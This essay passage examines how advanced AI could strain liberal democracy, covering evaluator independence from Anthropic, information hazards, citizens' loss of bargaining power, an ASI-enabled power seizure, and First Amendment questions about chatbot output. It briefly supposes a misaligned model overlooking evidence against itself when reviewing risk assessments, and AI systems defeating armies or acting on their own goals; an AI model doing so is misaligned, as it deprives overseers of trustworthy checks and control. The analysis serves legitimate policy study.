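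### Decisions faster than debate

Brandeis's condition, "If there be time", becomes harder to meet as AI gets faster. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of AI debate, warns that there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. An agent that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do more than eight years of thinking during a one-month public consultation. By the time people had agreed that its first decision was a mistake, the agent might have made thousands more based on that decision.

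Democracies have never debated every decision. Voters and legislators argue about the rules, and officials or machines act quickly within them. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to find out what is wrong. AI critics could also respond at machine speed, though people would then have to rely on them.

People can also try to slow the technology down, and Christiano thinks they probably should now. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI research. The obstacle is competition, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that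 Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down.

### Critics who depend on what they criticise

METR can review Anthropic's models only as long as Anthropic allows it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. The criticism is largely fair about METR's powers, but the reviews weren't necessarily worthless, since METR published conclusions that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid.

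Business ties can create similar conflicts. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. But Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that evaluators should not do significant other business with the companies they assess.

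Critics may also come to depend on the AI. In the search of 481 million records, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, because no team of people could have read them all. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment of risk from the company's models. A misaligned model might overlook evidence against itself, and a well-meaning one might share the blind spots of the model it was checking.

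The usual liberal remedy is to have many critics who depend on different people. Some of the most outspoken have been insiders. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said publicly that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Outsiders can get results too. After the activist Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's failings, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled several of them better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints Amodei's reply, in which he said something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. But many independent critics can still be wrong if they can't see the evidence, so governments may have to require companies to let inspectors in.

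### When publication does the harm

Open debate usually helps people deal with dangerous ideas because someone can answer them, but no reply can make a working recipe for a lethal virus safe. In 2011, Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Almost all the other failures of debate in this subject involve false information.

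Nielsen argues that a powerful truth-seeking AI would inevitably find dangerous truths closely related to useful ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and materials and to nuclear weapons. He doubts that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests can solve this, because people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and because users can cheaply remove the restrictions from models they can download.

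Mill's defence of free speech leaves room for some secrecy. He gave absolute protection only to thought and discussion, and Blasi notes that Mill protected more practical kinds of communication case by case. A state could therefore forbid someone to publish the steps for making a virus while leaving everyone free to argue that scientists should study it, or that the ban is foolish.

Drawing that line is harder when critics need the dangerous details to make their case. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the November redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for speeding up their own AI research. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was dangerous and how much was only valuable to competitors. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder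 for others to check.

A compromise is to let independent reviewers read the secret material and publish their verdict. METR negotiated a version of this in November, with the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This is much better than secrecy without review, and it may be the best option for a truly dangerous discovery. But most people still could not check the reviewers' reasoning, so they would need some assurance that the company could not dismiss reviewers for an unwelcome conclusion.

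## What gives citizens the power to keep their rights

METR depends on the AI companies it reviews for access. Citizens have usually had a stronger position with their governments, because governments need them. Soldiers can refuse to fire and workers can strike. Citizens' bargaining power is whatever they can withhold or threaten to make rulers respect their rights. Mill argued that heretics survived persecution only where they were too strong to crush. If AI systems could replace soldiers, workers and officials, people might still have excellent arguments for free speech but no way to make governments respect it.

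### Rights held by permission

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that rules of justice, such as respect for property, exist only because they are useful in ordinary human circumstances. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck people seize whatever will save them. He also imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. People would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, he thought, but not restrained by justice. The creatures would have no right to property, since "our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold it. *Hume on Resentment* takes him to mean that true society exists only among rough equals, whose interests help to determine the rules.

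Hume thought people plainly stood in this relation to animals, as the strong party. If AI systems greatly outperform people, people could become the weak party in relation to either the AI systems themselves or the few who control them.

Hume's examples suggest that he understood how the strong behave, even if one rejects his view of what they owe the weak. (Most people now think infants have rights, although infants can't resist anybody.) He wrote that Europeans' superiority over "Indians" tempted them to imagine that the Indians couldn't resist them, and they abandoned not only justice but also humanity, which was the weaker side's only protection. Women did better in his account. Men acting together were strong enough to deny them all property, but women could commonly "break the confederacy" and win a share of the rights. Hume put this down largely to charm, but a more general lesson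 is that a weak group has a chance of winning rights if it can divide the strong.

Rights that a government could take away at will may also be worth less while people still have them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in her choices at will and with impunity. On this view, an enslaved man whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because he has to keep the master content. Similarly, a journalist who knows that the government could silence her without consequences will probably choose her words carefully, even if it never does. Other philosophers count only actual interference as a loss of freedom, so they would consider her free until somebody stops her.

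### Why elites gave people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) concludes that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them, because the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. In the paper's model, a revolt always succeeds, but the amount of wealth that survives it varies. Varying the chance of success instead makes it easier to see what AI might change.

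Suppose a country of 100 people produces £1 million a year. Ten members of the elite get £55,000 each, and 90 citizens get £5,000 each. A successful revolt destroys a tenth of the economy and shares the rest among the citizens, who then get £10,000 a year each. A failed revolt leaves them with £2,000. If the chance of success is s, a citizen who revolts can expect a yearly income, in pounds, of

10,000s + 2,000(1 − s) = 2,000 + 8,000s

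She will revolt if this is more than she gets now, unless the elite make up the difference.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected income from revolting | Least the elite must pay each citizen | Yearly cost to the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | £8,000 | £3,000 | £270,000 |
| 50% | £6,000 | £1,000 | £90,000 |
| 37.5% | £5,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10% | £2,800 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0% | £2,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

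The citizens lose all their bargaining power at 37.5%, well before revolt becomes impossible. So AI could remove that power without making a government invincible. At 10%, the elite could even take £2,200 a year from each citizen without provoking a revolt.

The elite would offer votes instead of money because citizens can't rely on them to keep paying. Suppose a revolt has a 75% chance of success in only one year out of ten, perhaps during a recession or when the army is abroad, and almost no chance in the others. The elite can promise every citizen £3,000 a year, but they have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Even if they gave up their whole income in each dangerous year, a citizen would get about £6,100 once a decade, or £610 a year on average. Revolting is worth more to her, at £3,000 a year, so she revolts. The vote prevents this because she can use it to keep taxing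 the elite in the quiet years.

A more frequent threat of revolution makes the elite less likely to extend the vote. If the threat arose every second year, the elite could buy peace with payments in those years alone. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and got a welfare state early, became fully democratic only after its defeat in 1918.

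British history fits the model fairly well. Earl Grey, introducing the reform that became the 1832 Act, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The 1867 Act, which followed riots in Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Revolt in one country can also make governments elsewhere fear it. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) reports strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns and large popular mobilisations.

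Acemoglu and Robinson accept that, besides fear, changing values and rivalry within the elite mattered, especially in winning votes for women, who were in no position to seize the economy by force. A government with nothing to fear from its citizens might therefore still respect their rights.

The model is less useful for judging whether people would keep a vote they already have, because Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that nobody could take it back. They knew that coups happen, but thought it would be hard to exclude people once they had formed parties. Much of the difficulty is that soldiers, officials and crowds can refuse to cooperate. In the example, abolishing the vote would save the elite at least £270,000 every year. If citizens could no longer resist, only law, habit and conscience could keep the elite from abolishing it.

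### Losing bargaining power suddenly

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (April 2026), Michael Dickens argues that citizens could lose the power to keep their rights almost at once. He imagines that DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the ASI would defeat it. Congress could order DARPA to hand over control, but DARPA could refuse. Liberal democracy would then survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

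Alignment doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. An AI that does what its operators want gives them its power, whatever their aims. Dickens therefore thinks it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds such an AI first.

He sees two possible escapes. AI could advance slowly, with control spread widely at each step, or the superintelligence itself could refuse any order that would violate people's liberties. For the second to work, nobody could have the power to change it, or that person would be the real ruler. But then nobody could correct a mistake in how its makers had defined liberty. Popper valued democracy most for its ability to reverse errors, and this arrangement would give that up. A small group would also still decide how to train the superintelligence.

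Many people find Dickens's default too strong. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are racing one another, so perhaps none will get far enough ahead to defeat all the others. Military superiority has often failed to bring political control. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not establish stable governments there. Would-be dictators also need loyal staff, and staff can leak or sabotage their plans. One reader of Dickens's essay added that Oppenheimer didn't take over the country when he had the atomic bomb, and that a government would probably notice a dangerous project and take control of it first.

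The comparison between superintelligence and the atomic bomb is weaker than it looks. Oppenheimer could not have used the bomb without air crews. A superintelligence with enough robots might also be able to identify dissidents and collect taxes, which a bomb can't do. American commanders in Vietnam and Iraq depended on local people for information and on voters at home to tolerate casualties. Automated surveillance and automated soldiers would reduce both kinds of dependence.

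However, nobody would have all those machines at first. For some time, a would-be dictator would need power stations, chip factories and people to run them, and could lose any of these if enough people refused to cooperate. The length of that period probably matters more than the AI's intelligence. If it lasts for years, other people have time to react, and Dickens's outcome is far from certain.

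Competition between countries would not necessarily protect the people inside them. Ten governments, each with its own superintelligence, could limit one another's power while their citizens had only the rights their own government allowed. Citizens would also need power to be divided within their country, for example between the government, its courts and several companies. If the American government alone controlled a superintelligence, even democratically, more than 95% of the world's people would have no vote on its use.

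### Losing it slowly

Citizens could also lose their bargaining power without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labour and thought.

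Wages make up about 60% of American national income, so a government that wants revenue has to care whether people are healthy and educated enough to work. A government whose revenue comes from AI companies has less reason to care. Governments also recruit their police and soldiers from the population, which limits how badly they can treat people before the police and soldiers refuse orders or let somebody overthrow the government. AI systems that watched for unrest and carried out orders would weaken that limit.

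This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps human officers may fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that profit from AI can then spend some of those profits lobbying for wider use of it.

In the milder version of this future, people might be richer than ever and still hold elections. But politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, until voting had little effect on what the government did. Free speech might also survive but have little effect, with people free to complain as much as they liked because officials would not need to listen. In the worst version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

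Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income from abroad, usually from oil. The Gulf states are a useful warning because they show that a government can keep its citizens comfortable without letting them criticise it or vote it out. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly prosperous.

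*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. An interruption would give institutions time to adapt, but the incentive to replace people would return when progress resumed.

### A state can also be too weak

Citizens need some power over the state, but they also need a state with enough power to protect their rights. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use Acemoglu and Robinson's image of a narrow corridor between a despotic state that crushes society and an absent state that can't keep order or protect anybody's rights. If there are no police to stop it, a mob can silence a speaker as effectively as a censor can. Free societies stay in the corridor only as long as the state and organised citizens keep pushing back against each other, and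 a new technology can strengthen either side.

AI could push a society towards despotism by making people easier to watch. Governments record more camera footage than people have time to view, but an AI system could watch all of it as it came in and detect every minor offence. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually overlook this in people, but in 2022 the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall the software. If a government enforced the rules on protesters as strictly, punishing everyone who blocked a pavement or lacked a permit, it could suppress most demonstrations without passing a law against speech.

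The same technology could push a society the other way. People could use AI to hide money, invent identities or organise faster than officials could follow, and billions of AI agents might produce more activity than a government could monitor. Bullock and colleagues expect something like an arms race between those trying to monitor activity and those trying to conceal it.

Goldstein and Salib take some comfort from the possibility that technology could make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, which might give rulers more reason to fear revolt than they have today. But a weapon that any one person can use doesn't give citizens as a whole much bargaining power. A strike works because thousands of people agree to join it and can agree to stop. A lone extremist with a homemade virus doesn't represent other citizens, and fear of such an attack would give the government a strong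 argument for watching everyone.

### Why liberal institutions might hold

Goldstein and Salib still expect markets and democracy to cope with advanced AI. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but wrongly expected them to end in crisis. Property rights and free contracts produced growth, and democratic governments built welfare states and broke up monopolies like Standard Oil. Nobody could have predicted these solutions in detail, and Goldstein and Salib expect liberal societies to find similar ones for AI.

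Their first answer to Kulveit and colleagues is redistribution. Voters don't want to starve, so if AI took most people's jobs, nearly everyone would demand taxes and benefits. Redistribution would also give people money, so they would remain the economy's main customers. Companies would still make what people wanted, even if AI did all the work.

They also reject the comparison with oil states. The comparison draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who meant states that live on income from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners. If they refused to pay or shut down production, it would lose revenue, as it does in a strike. Norway has a great deal of oil, but its government needs votes and private companies and remains responsive.

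Citizens' power to keep their rights depends heavily on who owns the AI. The owner might be the government, a few competing companies, millions of ordinary people with cheap models, or the AI systems themselves. Goldstein and Salib think redistribution would spread ownership, which would make the state depend on more people. But they doubt that concentrated private ownership would leave citizens unable to keep their rights, because even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to seize its profits and share them out.

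This last argument comes from selectorate theory, which explains leaders' actions by whose support they need. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. Suppose a leader has £100 million to spend in a country of a million people, all of whom belong to the selectorate. She can hand it out as cash or spend it on a clean water supply worth £500 to each resident.

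| Supporters the leader needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of clean water to each | Better way to keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1,000,000 | £500 | Cash |
| 500,001 | About £200 | £500 | Clean water |

A democratic leader builds a water supply because it is the cheapest way to please a majority. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change this.

They are equally sceptical that one group could take permanent control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argued in 2022 that advanced AI could lock in one set of values indefinitely, assumed an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". No institution has ever had such dominance, and liberal democracies divide power partly to prevent it. A ruler who used AI agents to suppress people might also have to bargain with the agents. Agents with goals of their own and little wealth might want redistribution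 too.

Finally, people might not lose their economic value. Suppose an AI system could do an hour of a person's bookkeeping in three minutes, but could earn £1,000 an hour designing drugs. Those three minutes would cost £50 in lost drug design, so an employer would gain by paying a person anything less than £50 an hour to do the books. Wages could therefore rise as AI became more valuable. Goldstein and Salib admit that wages could fall instead if AI and people needed the same scarce resources, such as energy, or if AI ran out of more valuable work.

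### If elections stopped binding

Most of these replies assume that governments will keep obeying election results, an assumption that Dickens and Kulveit's team doubt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Goldstein, Salib and Yonathan Arbel, explicitly predicts that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

In selectorate theory, leaders reward the people whose support they need to stay in power. If losing an election would really remove a leader, she needs a majority, which is 500,001 people in an electorate of a million. If she could cancel the election and AI-run police would enforce her decision, she would need only the people able to switch the police off. She would then pay cash to those people, of whom there might be 100.

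Seizing an AI company's profits has a similar weakness. A court order works because officers carry it out and the company can't stop them. A company with a superintelligence might be able to stop them, and the easier it was for voters to take everything the company owned, the more reason it would have to weaken elections beforehand. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites accepted democracy when they stood to lose less from it than from the alternative. AI's owners would stand to lose a great deal from democracy if voters taxed away most of the world's income from AI.

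Redistribution also makes citizens depend on a government that used to depend on their wages and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since people would solve their economic problem by relying more on the state staying responsive. This could affect speech directly, because someone whose whole income is a monthly payment has good reason to avoid offending the office that sends it, unless the law makes the payment unconditional and somebody can enforce that law.

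Good wages would not necessarily restore the power to strike either. If the bookkeepers in the example earned £45 an hour and went on strike, AI could do their work for £50, so the strike would cost their employers only £5 an hour. Nineteenth-century factory owners had no such replacement for their workers. This difference weakens the comparison with Marx, because welfare states grew when industry and armies needed enormous numbers of people. Norway, too, was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

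Still, the pessimists have not shown that rights vanish as soon as rulers can safely ignore them. Democracies treat retired people rather well even though few of them work or fight, partly because they vote and partly because everyone else expects to grow old. Officials often obey courts out of habit or principle, without considering what would happen if they didn't. The more serious worry is that governments will replace those officials with AI systems that obey whoever gives the orders.

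Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest while elections still work. Voters could then tax AI and spread its ownership, which would give them a new kind of bargaining power to defend the vote. If they waited until governments no longer needed their work or military service, they would have little to offer in return for that ownership.

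## Whether AI output and AI systems have a right to free speech

The First Amendment would be a large obstacle to a US law limiting how AI systems argue, because it forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. A company could ask a court to strike down the law, and the result would depend on whether AI output is anyone's speech and, if so, whose.

### Three claims

People who say that AI output is free speech may be making any of three claims. The first is that the developer has a right to free speech that covers the output, because it arguably speaks through its system as a publisher speaks through a newspaper. The second is that listeners have a right to read what a chatbot writes, even if nobody is speaking. The third is that the AI system itself has the right and would be wronged if somebody silenced it. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and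 the usual justifications for free speech support some of them much more strongly than others.

| Justification | Developer | Listener | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | Indirect, through what others learn | Strong | Indirect, through what others learn |
| Self-government | Some, since its owners and staff may be citizens | Strong | None, unless it is a citizen |
| Autonomy | Depends on whether the output expresses anyone's views | Strong, unless the system manipulates them | Strong if it has interests of its own, otherwise none |

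Mill's argument about truth best supports the rights of listeners, since it was mainly about what they lose when speech is suppressed. A good objection to a new dam is as useful to them from a chatbot as from an engineer. Brandeis's argument about self-government also supports listeners' rights, because people need to hear the case for and against a policy before they vote on it.

Autonomy is the idea that people should be able to express their own views and decide for themselves what to believe. It is the only one of the three that could give an AI system a right to free speech for the system's own sake. It can also count against AI speech, since a system that secretly manipulates its users makes their beliefs less their own.

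### What courts have decided about chatbots

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway became one of the first American judges to face these questions. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and Conway refused on 21 May 2025. WUFT (2025) reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

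She therefore left the developer's claim open and partly recognised the listener's claim. These positions are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear what users have a First Amendment right to receive if the output isn't speech. She never had to resolve this because the case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could rule on it. Other judges are free to disagree with her. Branum (2026) notes in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* that similar suits continue over chatbots' alleged part in medical crises, violence and sexualised content for minors.

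The two sides in *Garcia* also disagreed over a precedent involving a cat. In 1983 the owners of Blackie, a cat that could apparently say a few words, challenged a city's demand that they buy a business licence. The appeals court held that Blackie was not a person and had no right to free speech, and that even if he had one, his owners did not need to assert it for him. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, Setzer's mother argued that the company was likewise attributing speech to something that wasn't a person, while the company called the precedent misplaced. The case is a fair precedent against an AI system's own right to speak, but it is much less relevant to whether people may listen to one.

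The most useful guidance on the developer's claim comes from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* discusses. If a platform's owners use AI to remove posts promoting a particular candidate, the AI carries out their choice of message. But Barrett doubted that any human being makes an expressive choice when the owners tell a language model only to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which those are. Her opinion doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a developer's rights may depend on how closely it controls its system's output.

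### An election law and three conversations

Suppose a state bans chatbots from urging anyone to vote for or against a candidate in the month before an election, but lets them describe the candidates' records. The law would affect at least three kinds of conversation. An undecided voter asks a chatbot to recommend the candidate who would do more for local schools. A campaign volunteer asks it to help write a leaflet. And a company has instructed its chatbot to mention the company's preferred candidate favourably whenever it can.

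Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues for protecting AI speech mainly for the sake of listeners, such as the undecided voter. He considers attacks on AI speech to be attacks on the listener, because they rest on the assumption that citizens can't be trusted with ideas the state thinks dangerous. His precedents include *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to tell the post office if they wanted to receive foreign communist propaganda.

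On this view, courts would probably strike down the election law. A law that singles out speech by its subject normally has to survive strict scrutiny, so the state would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. The state could cite the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues as evidence that AI is unusually persuasive. But the company would reply that political speech is supposed to persuade people, and that the state could have required disclosure or accuracy instead.

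Barthold assumes that citizens can weigh ideas and make up their own minds, an assumption that persuasive AI puts in doubt. His better argument is that if the First Amendment did not cover AI output, a state could order chatbots to stay silent about immigration enforcement or Gaza. He advises readers to imagine their enemies writing the orders. Listeners may be worse judges than he thinks, but that wouldn't make the state a better judge, as Mill argued with the example of Marcus Aurelius.

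Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, also lean towards protection. They count the rights of a program's creators, but think its users' rights to listen and to speak probably matter more. The right to speak covers the volunteer, who uses the chatbot much as he would a word processor. A law that stopped him from writing his leaflet would restrict ordinary human campaigning, so lawmakers would at least need to exempt text that a person asks for and publishes as his own. Even if AI output is protected, existing exceptions such as the one for defamation would still apply, as Volokh (2024) notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*.

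The company with a favoured candidate has the strongest claim to be speaking through its chatbot. Barthold argues that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set alignment goals and build guardrails, and that the Supreme Court has protected such control over newspapers, parades and social media. This argument is stronger when a company steers its chatbot towards its own views, because a developer aiming for neutrality has less of a message to protect. The undecided voter also has most reason to distrust a chatbot steered this way, at least if the company hides what it is doing.

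### The argument that nobody is speaking

Salib (2024), who also co-wrote *Liberalism Forever*, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything. The system has no constitutional rights. The user isn't the speaker, just as someone who asks a librarian a question isn't the one who answers it. The developer isn't speaking either, because it built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including many that nobody at the company holds or has thought of. Salib would give output some lesser protection where it helps people listen or speak, which would leave governments more room to regulate it.

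Under this argument, the state could probably stop the chatbot from recommending a candidate to the undecided voter. The volunteer would be protected once he adopted the leaflet as his own. The argument is weakest for the company that wrote its candidate into the chatbot's instructions, because the company did have a message and chose how to deliver it.

For such cases, *Of Slop and Swarms* offers a test borrowed from copyright law. Courts would consider how much a person contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten her prose would pass. A campaign operative who tells a swarm of agents to win votes and leaves them to write, post and refine thousands of messages would fail. The test would let a state ban unsupervised AI campaigning without restricting AI-assisted writing. Such a ban seems better targeted than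 one covering every recommendation a chatbot makes.

The essay also disputes the listener's claim. It argues that the Supreme Court's cases on the right to listen involved human speakers, and that a person who enjoys construction noise or whale song has no constitutional right to hear it. But a chatbot's answer, unlike those sounds, may contain arguments, such as reasons to vote for a school budget. If the right exists to let people consider arguments, it should arguably still apply when software composed them. *Lamont* also supports the listener's claim, because the Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted the propaganda, not those of its foreign senders.

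A further difficulty with Salib's view is that it could let governments suppress criticism. If chatbot output is nobody's speech, a state law that barred chatbots only from criticising the governor could be challenged only under the lesser protection for listeners. EFF's *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) warns that the government could ban chatbots for criticising the administration.

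Branum thinks the rule would also burden human speech, because somebody would have to decide which words came from humans. She describes a volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running for weeks. The First Amendment protects the agent's posts only if that one instruction makes them the volunteer's own, and nobody can tell whether it does by reading the posts. A court could decide this in a single lawsuit, but a platform could not do so for millions of posts, so it might require each user to prove they are a real person.

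American law might make that demand fairly easy to defend. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for adults visiting pornographic websites. Because children have no right to the material, the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied a standard more lenient than strict scrutiny. Branum fears that a state could use the same reasoning to defend compulsory checks on everyone who posts online, by treating the burden on people as a side effect of regulating machines. People would then have to identify themselves to someone before they could speak, although the Court has protected anonymous leaflets since 1960.

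She wants courts to ask instead whose rights a particular law burdens and whether the burden is justified. This is less simple than a rule that AI output is or isn't speech, but it handles the election law better. A court could protect the volunteer, let the state require the company to disclose its instructions, and make the state produce evidence before interfering with what the undecided voter asked for.

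### Punishing a developer for its limits

Developers also decide what customers may not do with their models. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and in 2026 the American government penalised it.

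On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

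The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in different courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Must the company have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
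| Did the government act because of Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the penalties anyway. The Pentagon had written in a memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the penalties went much further and purported to cut Anthropic off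 from military contractors even for business unrelated to the military.

The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the Pentagon had harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) excerpts the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic had called for limits on military AI for years and that the Pentagon had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon acted against the company only when Anthropic rejected a contract term.

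The California judge had used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's restrictions had also been in force for two years, during which the government praised its work and gave it high security clearances, so she doubted that the restrictions alone explained the penalties. The refusal in February 2026 was new, but it was both contractual and public, which makes the causes hard to separate. The evidence of retaliation seems strongest for the broadest penalties, because a contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude but doesn't easily explain why agencies with no part in national security had to stop too.

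Neither ruling established whether a developer's limits are themselves speech. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes the California decision but notes that it left this question open. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit in something isn't automatically punishing it for speech, although officials' insults about a "WOKE COMPANY" suggested speech was part of the reason.

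The distinction matters because the appeals court counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as a way of manipulating the product, while Barthold would call much the same choices editorial control. If he is right, a government that penalises a company for how it trains its model is penalising expression directly, and the company wouldn't need to prove that officials disliked its press statements. The argument seems stronger for training a model to refuse to write propaganda than for a contract that forbids a customer to use the model for surveillance, because such a contract is closer to an ordinary condition of sale.

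The appeals ruling could affect many companies besides outspoken AI developers. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but held that its motives were irrelevant. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the government could apply the same definition to any supplier able to push out software updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that the Pentagon could now designate any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that Pentagon officials disliked. She did not reach the First Amendment question.

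In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have just refused the deal, because an army can't safely depend on technology that a supplier may switch off. He would not want Elon Musk to be able to withdraw Starlink from a war Musk considered unauthorised. But Patel objects to the attempt to destroy a company for declining to sell on the government's terms. He also worries that officials with broad powers over AI safety could call a model "manipulative" for telling users that the administration's tariffs were misguided. Much of what citizens hear about their government may soon come through such models, so pressure on a few developers could have the same effect as censoring millions of people.

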